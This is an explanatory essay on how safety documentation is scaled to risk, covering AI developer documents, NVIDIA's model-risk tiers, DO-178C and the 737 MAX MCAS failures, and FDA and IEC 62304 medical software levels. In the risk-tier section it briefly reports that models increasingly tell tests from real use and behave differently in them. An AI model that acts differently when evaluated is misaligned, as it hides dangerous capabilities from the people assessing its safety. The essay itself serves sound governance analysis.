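# Risk-tiered safety documentation for AI developers and its link to engineering practice

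## What safety documents are for and how they can vary with risk

Safety documentation is an AI developer's written account of what a system is for, how the developer built and tested it, what harm it could do and what should prevent that harm. Companies that build the most capable models now commonly publish at least part of this account, and the European Union and California require some of it by law. The laws and the companies' own policies increasingly tie the amount of documentation to how dangerous the system is. This leaves the practical problems of deciding which documents each level of danger requires and keeping those documents consistent with what the engineers actually do.

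The evidence that more documentation means more safety is thin. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, analysed 37 proposed formats for AI documents and 22 empirical studies of how people use them. They found plausible accounts of how documents might help: by warning the people who build on a system, giving departments a common basis for discussing risks, prompting developers to think about harm, and making development more careful in general. But they found little empirical evidence connecting documents to better outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats the design of documentation that reliably reduces risk, rather than only adding transparency, as an unsolved problem.

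### Kinds of document and their readers

The model card is the shortest of the common documents and describes a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. A system card is the longer safety report that an AI company publishes with a major release, and it often also covers the filters and tools around the model.

A safety framework, which comes earlier, is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Its core is a set of conditional promises. For example, a company might promise to add security and monitoring if a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

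Developers write a technical file for the authorities. According to *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), the EU's AI Act requires this file to cover the system's intended purpose, design and data, the test procedures and performance figures, the handling of risks, and a plan for monitoring the system once it is on the market.

Finally, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Readers can challenge it by finding a step that does not follow or evidence too weak to support the claim that rests on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents a safety case as a diagram that runs from one top-level goal through subgoals to the evidence beneath them, and holds that safety cases need attention throughout a system's life, not only at deployment.

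Different readers need different things from safety documents. An engineer who builds on somebody else's model needs to know where it fails. A manager has to decide whether to release a model, a customer wants to know what not to use it for, and a regulator wants proof that the developer followed the rules. One document rarely serves them all. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen review, non-technical practitioners used a model's documentation to judge its risks, and a significant proportion of them could not correctly identify what the model was for. The people who write documentation are also often not the people who benefit from it, and many of them think that writing it well does little for their chances of promotion.

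### Records, reports and gates

A record is material that a task generates as people carry it out, such as a test log, a dataset version or the change history of a piece of code. A report is a document written for a reader, usually afterwards, that summarises records and draws conclusions from them. Model cards, system cards and technical files are largely reports. Software engineers routinely keep the two apart. The international standard for life-cycle documentation, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), has a separate clause on records and another that maps documentation items to the life-cycle processes they belong to.

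Suppose a log shows that a model completed 3 of 40 hacking tasks and that the testers stopped early because a server failed. The report might describe the model as having "limited cyber capability". That description is consistent with the log, but readers need to be able to trace it back to the log to see how little evidence supports it. Traceability is the engineering term for being able to follow a link from a claim or requirement to the design, code, test and result that support it.

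Documents can also hold up decisions, such as releases. A gate is a decision that nobody may make until someone has approved a specified document. Gates can be small. Winecoff and Bogen describe forms in which a particular answer in a fixed field schedules a review or requires the team to add a safeguard before continuing. They also warn that fixed answers oversimplify and that such forms can miss risks their designers didn't list. Still, a gate gives at least one person a reason to read the document, though that person may not be free to refuse approval.

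### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a level assigned to a system according to the harm it could do, and it determines what the developer must do and document. For example, the worst a spam filter ordinarily does is bury a wanted message or let a fraudulent one through, and the customer can often notice and correct the mistake. One page of documentation is enough for the filter. It should state where the training messages came from, which version is running, how often the filter makes each kind of error, and whom to tell when it does.

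The other system is a general-purpose model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. One misuse could harm people who have never dealt with the company, and nobody can call an attack back once it has run. So the company should write down:

- how it expects an attacker might use the model;
- what the model managed in tests of its hacking ability, and with which tools;
- how well the safeguards held when testers tried to get round them;
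- who can reach the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy;
- what danger remains, and who decided that it was acceptable.

Somebody has to settle each of these points before release, though most of them do not arise for the spam filter. The EU's AI Act also varies its requirements with risk. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) summarizes the Act as setting few duties for minimal-risk systems and a comprehensive set for high-risk ones.

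Companies have created their own risk tiers. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* gives each model a model risk (MR) score from MR1 to MR5, and models with higher scores require more documentation and a more senior reader.

| Score | What the developer documents | Who reviews or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| MR1 or MR2 | Evaluation results | No further review stated |
| MR3 | Evaluation results and measures against the risks | Periodic review |
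| MR4 | A detailed risk assessment | The leader of the business unit |
| MR5 | A detailed risk assessment | An independent committee |

The document has the same name at MR4 and MR5, and only the approver changes. NVIDIA's example of an independent committee is its own AI ethics committee, so "independent" seems to mean independent of the business unit, not of the company.

The case for tiers is that they direct effort to systems that could cause harm. This saves work, and it also makes the high-risk documents more likely to get proper attention. Winecoff and Bogen report that people short of time copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. The spam-filter team would have good reason to do the same if it had to complete the same long form as the team with the hacking model, and reviewers who see many such forms will probably learn to skim. Shorter forms for low-risk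 systems therefore help keep reviewers reading the high-risk ones carefully.

However, the tier can be wrong. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical thresholds for risk, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks typically do not, so developers set the tier using judgement and tests of what a model can do. These tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in it, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A tier that is too low also tends to go undetected, because it calls for fewer tests and reviewers and the developer never produces the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

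The other weakness is that the developer usually sets the tier and gains from a low one, which means less work, fewer approvals and an earlier release. Bengio and colleagues cite the argument that developers' incentives fit badly with thorough risk assessment, and they find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Developers therefore have a steady incentive to choose the lower tier in doubtful cases, though this doesn't show that they cheat. An outsider who sees only the final tier cannot tell how doubtful the case was.

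### How papers come apart from the work

Even if a developer sets the tier honestly and writes every document it calls for, the documents may still have little to do with the work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) described the general pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many offices, plans and procedures when researchers kept finding that people did not follow them.

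Their answer was that formal structure gives an organisation legitimacy. A society has fixed ideas about what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that fits them gains money, trust and protection from blame, whether or not the arrangements help with the job. But general rules suit particular tasks poorly, and rules from different sources contradict one another. Close inspection would expose these problems, so the organisation keeps its formal structure for show, lets its members work as circumstances require, and turns inspection into a ritual. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of formal rules and documents from what members do *decoupling*.

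In one of their examples, firms commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes, because the analyses make a plan respectable to investors. If the plan fails, managers can use the same analyses to show that they acted prudently. A safety document can serve the same purpose after an accident. It is then ceremonial, meaning that it satisfies an outside demand but neither describes nor changes the work. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". A ceremonial document can be long, well written and correct in every sentence that anyone could check, so length and polish don't show whether a document is ceremonial.

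Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They took no position on whether it does harm overall, and they thought the good faith it encourages might even serve an organisation well in the long run. That defence is weaker for safety documents, because a regulator who allows a release based on a document that does not describe the system has learned nothing about the danger. Their theory also gives some reason to expect this problem with AI, though that is a prediction and not a finding about any AI company. They held that ceremony flourishes where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, and safety is very hard to appraise because outsiders cannot tell whether care or luck prevented an accident. They added that accrediting bodies and government agencies often take part in the ceremony by accepting credentials at face value.

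### Documents as the output of work

In *The artefacts of risk management*, accounting professor Michael Power (2016) gives the checklist of a pilot or a surgeon as an example of a document that does its job. People use it at the place and time of the danger. The same checklist may also stay on file so that managers and investigators can judge compliance later. Power thinks the trouble starts when this second use draws attention away from the first. He writes that many studies suggest people put as much effort into protecting themselves with a defensible audit trail as into anything else, and that such trails may raise the overall risk.

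One remedy is to produce each document during the lifecycle tasks that developers have to do anyway, such as collecting data, training, testing, releasing and monitoring. Whoever collects the data describes the dataset while collecting it, and testing produces the test report. Winecoff and Bogen found that developers forget what they did not write down at the time, and that reconstructing it later is slow and prone to error.

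*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), where SDLC stands for software development life cycle, takes the idea furthest. It describes turning policies into checks that a computer can run and having the engineering tools generate the documentation. That would suit many developers. Fifteen practitioners and researchers were interviewed by Lucaj and colleagues, who heard that developers would in practice mainly log what their tools produce automatically while they code. But a tool can log which dataset a team used and can hardly log why the team thought it good enough, and readers often need such reasons to judge a risk. People have to write them by hand, and Winecoff and Bogen point out that hand-maintained text goes out of date first.

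There is a further limit. A document that comes straight out of the testing will be true to the tests, but if nobody tested for hacking ability it will be a faithful account of inadequate work. The lifecycle idea therefore needs something like a risk tier to say which tasks must take place at all, just as a tier needs the lifecycle idea if its documents are to be more than ceremony. Five questions bring out how a given scheme combines the two, whether it governs aircraft software or frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models:

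1. What sets the risk tier? It may be a number, a test result or somebody's judgement, and it matters whose.
2. What does the tier change in the documents? A higher tier can demand more of them, more detail in each, or merely a more senior signature.
3. Which lifecycle task produces each document? If there is none, somebody is writing it for the reader alone.
4. Which decision waits for it?
5. Who can discover that it is wrong? That takes access to the records as well as the report, and a person who loses nothing by speaking up.

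## Aircraft software: documents set by the severity of a failure

Aviation authorities judge most software in modern airliners against one standard, DO-178C. RTCA, an American non-profit, completed it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard lists objectives, such as writing testable requirements, and developers must meet more of them the worse a failure would be. It does not prescribe a programming language or testing tool. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its rules, and manufacturers may propose another.

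### How a failure fixes the software level

A system safety assessment, rather than the programmers, determines how strict DO-178C's requirements are for a piece of software. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* points out that this assessment comes before anyone applies the standard. Engineers consider what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or did the wrong thing, then put the worst effect into one of five classes.

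A catastrophic failure may kill people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure may seriously or fatally injure some passengers, or leave the crew much less able to cope. A major failure significantly reduces the safety margin or adds significantly to the crew's work, while a minor one does so only slightly, for example by forcing a routine change of flight plan. Failures in the last class don't affect safety. Each class corresponds to a software level.

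| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | None |

These totals apply to DO-178C. Some older accounts give 66, 65, 57 and 28, the counts for its predecessor, DO-178B. A check is independent if someone other than the item's author carries it out, so a colleague from the same company qualifies.

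Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* sets out, by level, the coverage rules for how much of the program the tests must exercise. Statement coverage means the tests run every statement. Decision coverage also requires them to make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds a requirement for evidence that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

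The steps between levels are uneven. Level A has only two objectives that level B lacks: MC/DC, and a check on machine instructions that the compiler adds with no match in the source code. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) lists the compiler check among the "hidden objectives" of the older version, which implied it in the text but left it out of the tables. Level A also requires twelve more independent checks than level B. The big drop is from level C to level D, which has 36 fewer objectives. Most of those removed are about detailed design and code.

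### From objectives to documents

Every objective belongs to a process in the software's life cycle, and meeting it produces what the standard calls life cycle data. European guidance, in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level and to develop all the associated data. The main items are these:

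| Process | What the team has to do | Life cycle data |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide how to develop and check the software | Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, with more detailed plans |
| Requirements | State what the software must do | Software Requirements Data |
| Design | Work out the architecture and detailed requirements | Design Description |
| Coding and integration | Write the code and build the program that will fly | Source Code, Executable Object Code |
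| Verification | Review the work and test the program | Software Verification Cases and Procedures, Software Verification Results |
| Configuration management | Keep track of versions and known faults | Software Configuration Index, Problem Reports |
| Quality assurance | Confirm that the team followed its plans | Software Quality Assurance Records |
| Certification liaison | Account to the authority for the finished work | Software Accomplishment Summary |

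Engineers need most of this material anyway. Much of it consists of records, though the Software Accomplishment Summary is a report. The authority receives at least that summary, the certification plan and the configuration index, and it can ask to see the rest.

The standard also requires a project to define entry and exit criteria for each process and show that it followed them, so coding should not begin on requirements that have not yet met their criteria. Authorities review the work at several stages, starting at the end of planning, and must certify the aircraft before it can enter service.

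### One requirement at level A and at level D

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if the landing gear is still up below 800 feet. At level A, the team turns this into a high-level requirement that the software switch on the warning within half a second whenever the gear is up and the height is below 800 feet. The team then writes low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from. For example, one might be that the software reads the height twenty times a second, ignores readings that the sensor marks as invalid, and switches on the warning after three low readings in a row.

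The team links each low-level requirement to the high-level requirement it comes from and to the lines of code that implement it. It writes tests from the requirements, links each test to the requirement it checks, and files the results with the tested version of the program. A reviewer who did not write the code compares it with the low-level requirements.

The next step is coverage analysis. The decision in the code has two conditions, gear up and height below 800 feet. Two tests are enough for decision coverage: one with the gear up at 500 feet, where the warning should sound, and one with the gear down at 500 feet, where it should not. But if a fault made the height comparison always true, both tests would still pass. MC/DC requires a further test with the gear up at a height such as 3,000 feet, where a false warning would expose the fault.

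The links must work in both directions. Suppose a programmer added a line that silences the warning during ground maintenance and forgot to remove it. A reviewer who traces each line of code back to a requirement will find none for this one, and the team must then justify the line or delete it.

At level D the team still links the high-level requirement to the aircraft's requirement, tests the finished program against it and keeps the result. It need not write low-level requirements, trace the code to anything or measure coverage. The rule about three low readings could therefore exist only in the code, and the forgotten maintenance line could remain if it caused no test to fail. The standard allows this because a level D failure should be only a minor nuisance.

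Neither level protects much against a bad requirement. If 800 feet is too low for the crew to react, the team can complete every link and pass every test, and the warning will still come too late. The safety assessment and the engineering of the whole aircraft have to catch such mistakes, and they also supply the class that the software level depends on.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was an older airliner updated with larger engines. Boeing mounted these engines higher and further forward so they would fit. In some manoeuvres with the nose high, the control column no longer gave pilots the smooth resistance that the rules require. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS took the angle of attack, the angle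 at which the wing meets the air, from one sensor at a time. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from such a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Two inquiries examined how the function passed certification. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff in Congress wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The House report is more accusatory, but the two agree on most of the points relevant here.

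Boeing assigned different hazard classes to different failures of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing rated the loss of the function as minor, with a permitted probability of one in a thousand. The limit for a failure condition rated hazardous was one in ten million. Boeing met that limit by multiplying the probability of a system failure by one in a thousand, to account for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. By this calculation, a system failure probability of one in ten thousand was acceptable. The reviewers objected that the extra factor came from guidance for choosing flight tests and was not a standard way of showing compliance.

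The classes also depended on assumptions about the crew. A Boeing employee noted in an internal email of May 2014, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that an MCAS failure was minor if a cockpit alert warned the crew of it and major if not. Boeing considered a dedicated warning light but instead relied on an existing light for the speed trim system, of which MCAS was technically a part.

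The design assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an unintended activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

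Boeing had contrary evidence from its own simulator. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded this in an internal requirements document in July 2015 and repeated it in six updates up to 2018. Boeing never passed the finding to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to, so the FAA worked from documents that left it out.

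Engineers use "authority" to mean how far a system can move the controls, and in what conditions. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then expanded its authority after flight tests showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed. The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

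The programme's leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

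Boeing did not update the safety assessment, which covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements. That revision contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it regarded high speed as the critical case, so adding low speeds seemed to make no difference. It also held that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. A separate analysis of combined failures had considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, with one lost and the other giving false readings. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic and did not reopen the analysis when it introduced MCAS.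 Considering only the worst case can easily hide a change that makes a milder failure deadly, and here nobody worked through what false readings from a single sensor, a much more likely event, would now do to the aircraft and its crew.

The review team also reported a perception that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already settled. Boeing had updated the assessments from those for the previous 737 and did not seem to have used them to find new hazards in MCAS. This comes close to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, because engineers maintained the documents but the design had stopped depending on them.

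### Who could have found the mistake

The FAA was supposed to check Boeing's work independently, but it had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think it unsafe in itself. But the FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, against about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several documents, and the reviewers concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from these which signals the function used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

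The FAA initially retained approval of two safety assessments relevant to MCAS. It delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a revision of the other because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated final approval of that assessment to Boeing as well. Both assessments still required approval, but Boeing was now responsible for granting it. Certification followed two months later.

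Boeing also had a motive to make MCAS look ordinary. In minutes of a 2013 meeting, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees warned that presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that the FAA received information, but faulted how Boeing presented it. None of the 88 issue papers the FAA and Boeing produced to settle difficult points dealt specifically with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had understood the function, it would probably have needed an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the pilots'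 main pitch control.

### Does the standard cause the safety record?

Airliners are very safe. The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a single passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. It credits the FAA's certification process with a major role. It is harder to tell how much DO-178C contributes, because no comparable fleet operates without it, and the same aircraft also have trained crews, duplicated equipment, regular maintenance and investigators who study every serious accident.

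There is also a logical gap between system safety targets and the objectives of DO-178C. The targets are probabilities, such as one failure in ten million, while the objectives concern whether the software is correct. Meeting 71 objectives rather than 62 does not yield a failure rate. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, has tried to bridge the gap by treating verification as grounds for confidence that a program has no faults and so will never fail because of one. This gives the objectives a rationale but doesn't show how much confidence each one justifies.

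NASA and the FAA have worked on an alternative to a fixed list, which they call Overarching Properties. An applicant would argue that the system has three properties: its specified behaviour is the behaviour people want, the finished system meets the specification, and anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. This resembles the safety cases of military aviation, and it starts with the question that MCAS raised, whether the specified behaviour was right. It is also harder for the regulator, who has to judge an argument rather than verify a checklist.

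The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that Boeing and the FAA both regarded the 737 MAX's certification as compliant. It took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was fundamentally flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was milder, but it also argued that complying with every rule does not ensure safety, because rules cannot cover every interaction in a complex system.

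Defenders can answer that Boeing departed from good practice. The company had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the industry's guide to developing whole aircraft systems, but the reviewers found that it had not used some of the guidance that applied to MCAS. Boeing also relied on pilots before trying to design the hazard out, which went against its own instructions. This defense holds for DO-178C, since neither inquiry traced the crashes to a coding error. It is weaker for the arrangement as a whole, because the software level under DO-178C comes from the assessment that went wrong.

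### What would carry over to trained models

Much of DO-178C does not depend on how the software was made. The developer of a trained model can classify failures by their worst effect, record which data and code produced each version, and have someone other than the author check the tests. The MCAS case also suggests a rule that any developer could adopt, which is to update a system's safety assessment before release whenever the system's powers change.

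Requirements are harder to trace to code in a neural network, because its behaviour comes mainly from its weights and engineers cannot generally identify the ones that carry out a particular requirement. Coverage is also much less informative. The code that runs a network repeats the same few operations, so a handful of inputs may execute every statement while leaving nearly all of the model's possible behaviour untested. Searching the code for lines without a purpose would not reveal an unwanted ability either. DO-178C has supplements for design models, object-oriented programs and mathematical proof, but none for machine learning.

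Setting the level would also be harder for a general-purpose model. Boeing's engineers knew which aircraft MCAS was for and which surface it moved, yet they misjudged what it could do. The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what its customers will connect it to, so it cannot list every function whose failure it would need to classify.

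## Medical device software: two levels of documentation at the FDA

Medical device manufacturers have to tell the regulator what each device is for, so they can work out the effects of a software failure more easily than developers of general-purpose models can. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bases its documentation levels on those effects. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) contains its current recommendations for the premarket submission, the file that a manufacturer sends to the FDA for review before marketing a device. It describes two levels, Basic and Enhanced Documentation. The recommendations are not binding, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

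### The test for Enhanced Documentation

A device needs Enhanced Documentation if a failure or flaw in any of its software functions could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or anyone else nearby. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The word "probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. All other device software needs Basic Documentation.

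Manufacturers have to judge the risk before taking any controls into account. The maker of a ventilator, for example, must ask what a software failure would do if the ventilator had no alarms or backups. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity. This makes sense because the FDA uses the documents to check the controls. If good controls lowered the documentation level, a manufacturer could claim to have them and then submit less evidence that they work.

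The FDA recommends Enhanced Documentation for four kinds of blood product device, including the software that blood banks use to stop the release of unsuitable blood. It also generally expects Enhanced Documentation for class III devices, which face the strictest review, and for devices combined with a drug or biological product. In those last two cases, the manufacturer can argue for Basic Documentation.

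The FDA gives 27 examples: 13 are Basic, 13 are Enhanced and one, a hip prosthesis, has no software. An implanted sensor that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs is a class III device but needs only Basic documentation, because the danger comes from the implant and the operation, and the software runs on a reader outside the body.

In other examples, the level depends on how doctors will use the result. A phone application that tracks eye movements to help assess concussion is Basic, partly because it is only an aid to diagnosis. An AI program that screens images for retinal disease is Enhanced, because a false result could lead to serious injury. A manufacturer can therefore influence the level through the use it claims for the device. But an aid can also be Enhanced, as is the case for a test that helps doctors manage a viral infection in transplant patients.

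The manufacturer chooses the level and explains its choice in the submission. It can ask for the FDA's opinion before submitting, and the FDA can request more information during the review.

### What each level submits

| Element | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation level | The level chosen and the reasons | Same |
| Software description | Functions, inputs, outputs and platforms | Same |
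| Risk management file | Plan, risk assessment and final report | Same |
| Requirements specification | Full document | Same |
| Architecture | Diagrams of the modules and the flow of data | Same |
| Design specification | Not submitted | Full document |
| Development and maintenance practices | Summary, or a declaration of conformity to parts of the standard IEC 62304 | Summary with full configuration management and maintenance plans, or a declaration covering more of the standard |
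| Testing | Summary of all testing, with the full protocol and report for the whole system | The same, with full protocols and reports for single units and their integration |
| Version history | Each tested version and what changed | Same |
| Known faults left in the software | List, with the effect of each on safety | Same |

Only three of the ten elements differ between the two levels, mainly in what the FDA reads. A manufacturer at the Basic level should still document the software design, but it keeps that document in the design history file (the records showing how the design came about), and the FDA can ask for it. Under DO-178C, by contrast, a lower software level removes some of the work.

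The FDA also wants manufacturers to write the records as they do the work. It warns that a design history compiled long after development "could raise concerns" about whether the developer controlled the process. Engineers should have built and tested the software from the design specification, not written the specification afterwards to describe existing code. A carefully backdated specification would be hard to recognise in a submission, but reviewers can compare it with the version history. At a webinar transcribed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), an official said reviewers often ask which version of the software a two-year-old test had used.

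An amended quality regulation that took effect in February 2026 changed the rules behind the design history file. It incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 and no longer uses the term "design controls". The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

### A sepsis alarm at both levels

One of the FDA's examples is critical care software that reads vital signs, laboratory results and patient details from the electronic record. The software warns staff when a patient has, or is at risk of, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA places it at the Enhanced level because a missed alarm could lead to death or serious injury.

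Suppose the software uses blood lactate levels. Some laboratories report them in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 4 is worryingly high in the first unit but harmless in the second, so software that confuses the two could fail to warn that a patient is deteriorating.

At either level, the manufacturer would list the missed alarm in its risk assessment, with the confusion of units as one cause. It would name the control, which is to read the unit attached to each result and convert the number if necessary. It would point to the requirement that contains this control and to the test that checks it. It would also give the FDA a diagram showing where laboratory results enter the software, and a report of system tests in which it fed in patient records and noted whether the alarm sounded.

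With Enhanced Documentation, the reviewer would also see how the conversion works and what the software does if a laboratory sends no unit. The submission would include the tests of the conversion function alone and of its connection to the hospital's records. With Basic Documentation, the reviewer would learn only that the manufacturer had run such tests and whether the software passed. If every record in the system tests used millimoles, the reviewer would have to ask whether anyone had tested the other unit.

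Neither level shows whether the alarm recognises sepsis well in real patients. Clinical testing belongs to another part of the submission.

Until 2023, the FDA also required a separate traceability analysis, usually a matrix linking requirements, design, tests and hazards. FDA officials said at the webinar that reviewers would instead trace particular hazards through the other documents and ask for more if they found problems. One participant objected that IEC 62304 requires the matrix anyway. Manufacturers therefore still have to trace their requirements internally, but reviewers no longer receive a document made mainly to show the links.

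### From three levels to two

The FDA's previous recommendations, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Software Contained in Medical Devices* (2005), had three Levels of Concern. The level was Major if a failure could cause death or serious injury, Moderate if it could cause minor injury, and Minor if injury was unlikely. Manufacturers already had to choose the level before considering controls.

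*Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) gives the FDA's reasons for the change. The agency wanted a simpler scheme that required only the minimum information needed, and it wanted to reflect newer standards and a 2016 law that had removed some software from the definition of a device. These reasons concern clarity and burden rather than findings about patient harm. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Makes First Significant Changes to Premarket Medical Device Software Guidance*, added that the old tier, the Level of Concern, had often served no purpose beyond appearing in the submission.

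The FDA's November 2021 draft of the new scheme would have required Enhanced Documentation for every class III device, every combination product, the blood devices, and anything that could cause death or serious injury. *Device group urges FDA to refine software function guidance* (Eglovitch, 2022) reported the objections. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued that the documentation level should depend on the risk of the software function, because being part of a class III device does not by itself make software dangerous. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, opposed automatic Enhanced status for combination products. GE Healthcare wanted more examples.

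The FDA granted much of what the companies asked for. It let manufacturers argue for Basic documentation in the disputed categories and raised the number of examples from 5 to 27. AdvaMed had also asked for 90 days to adapt, and the FDA allowed 60.

Makers of Moderate devices probably benefited most. FDA officials expected many of these devices to become Basic, so their makers would no longer have to submit a design specification. This contradicts an earlier prediction by StarFish Medical, a device development company, which had concluded from the draft that former Moderate devices would move up to Enhanced and face the largest increase in work.

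Makers of Minor devices now submit architecture diagrams, a description of their development practices and a list of known faults, none of which they needed to send in 2005. They also submit the full requirements, where a summary used to be enough. For Major devices, which become Enhanced, the FDA asked in 2005 for examples of unit and integration testing and now asks for all the test protocols and reports. Every manufacturer also submits a fuller risk management file in place of a table of hazards.

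So the change reduced the paperwork for medium-risk devices and increased it for the lowest-risk ones. A forehead thermometer now needs the same set of documents as a device that could cause a minor injury. This undoes some of the reduction in paperwork that tiers are meant to bring, although the thermometer's documents should still be short.

### Safety classes in IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It divides the work into processes, the processes into activities, and most activities into tasks, as the IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) explains. The development activities run from planning and requirements through architecture, detailed design, coding and testing to release.

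The manufacturer assigns the software to class A if a failure could not cause injury or unacceptable risk, to class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and to class C if it could cause death or serious injury. The class determines which activities the team must carry out and document. For example, classes B and C require an architecture, but only class C requires a detailed design for each software unit. The standard therefore affects how teams build the software, unlike the FDA's levels, which mostly affect what the manufacturer submits.

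Software can require Enhanced Documentation at the FDA without being class C under IEC 62304, because the two systems treat risk controls outside the software differently. Under IEC 62304, according to the engineering software company MathWorks, manufacturers consider the worst hazardous situation after accounting for those controls. Suppose an infusion pump has a separate mechanical valve that prevents a dangerous dose even if the software fails. The valve might lower the software to class B or A, but the pump would still need Enhanced Documentation because the manufacturer has to ignore the valve when choosing the FDA documentation level.

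An FDA official said at the webinar that classes A and B largely correspond to Basic documentation and class C to Enhanced in the part of the submission on development practices, but not in other parts. He advised manufacturers to determine the safety class and the documentation level separately. Class A, the least demanding, fits worst because even a Basic submission includes architecture diagrams, which class A does not require. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, concludes that the FDA no longer permits a class A approach and recommends that manufacturers work to class C throughout. Doing so would avoid mistakes in matching the two schemes, but manufacturers would lose the benefit of the lower classes' lighter requirements.

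A second edition of IEC 62304 may replace the three classes with two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I would essentially replace class A, and Level II would combine classes B and C. The FDA's division roughly combines A and B and keeps C separate, so the two schemes would still classify software that could cause a minor injury differently. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. The institute thought the new edition might not be published until 2029.

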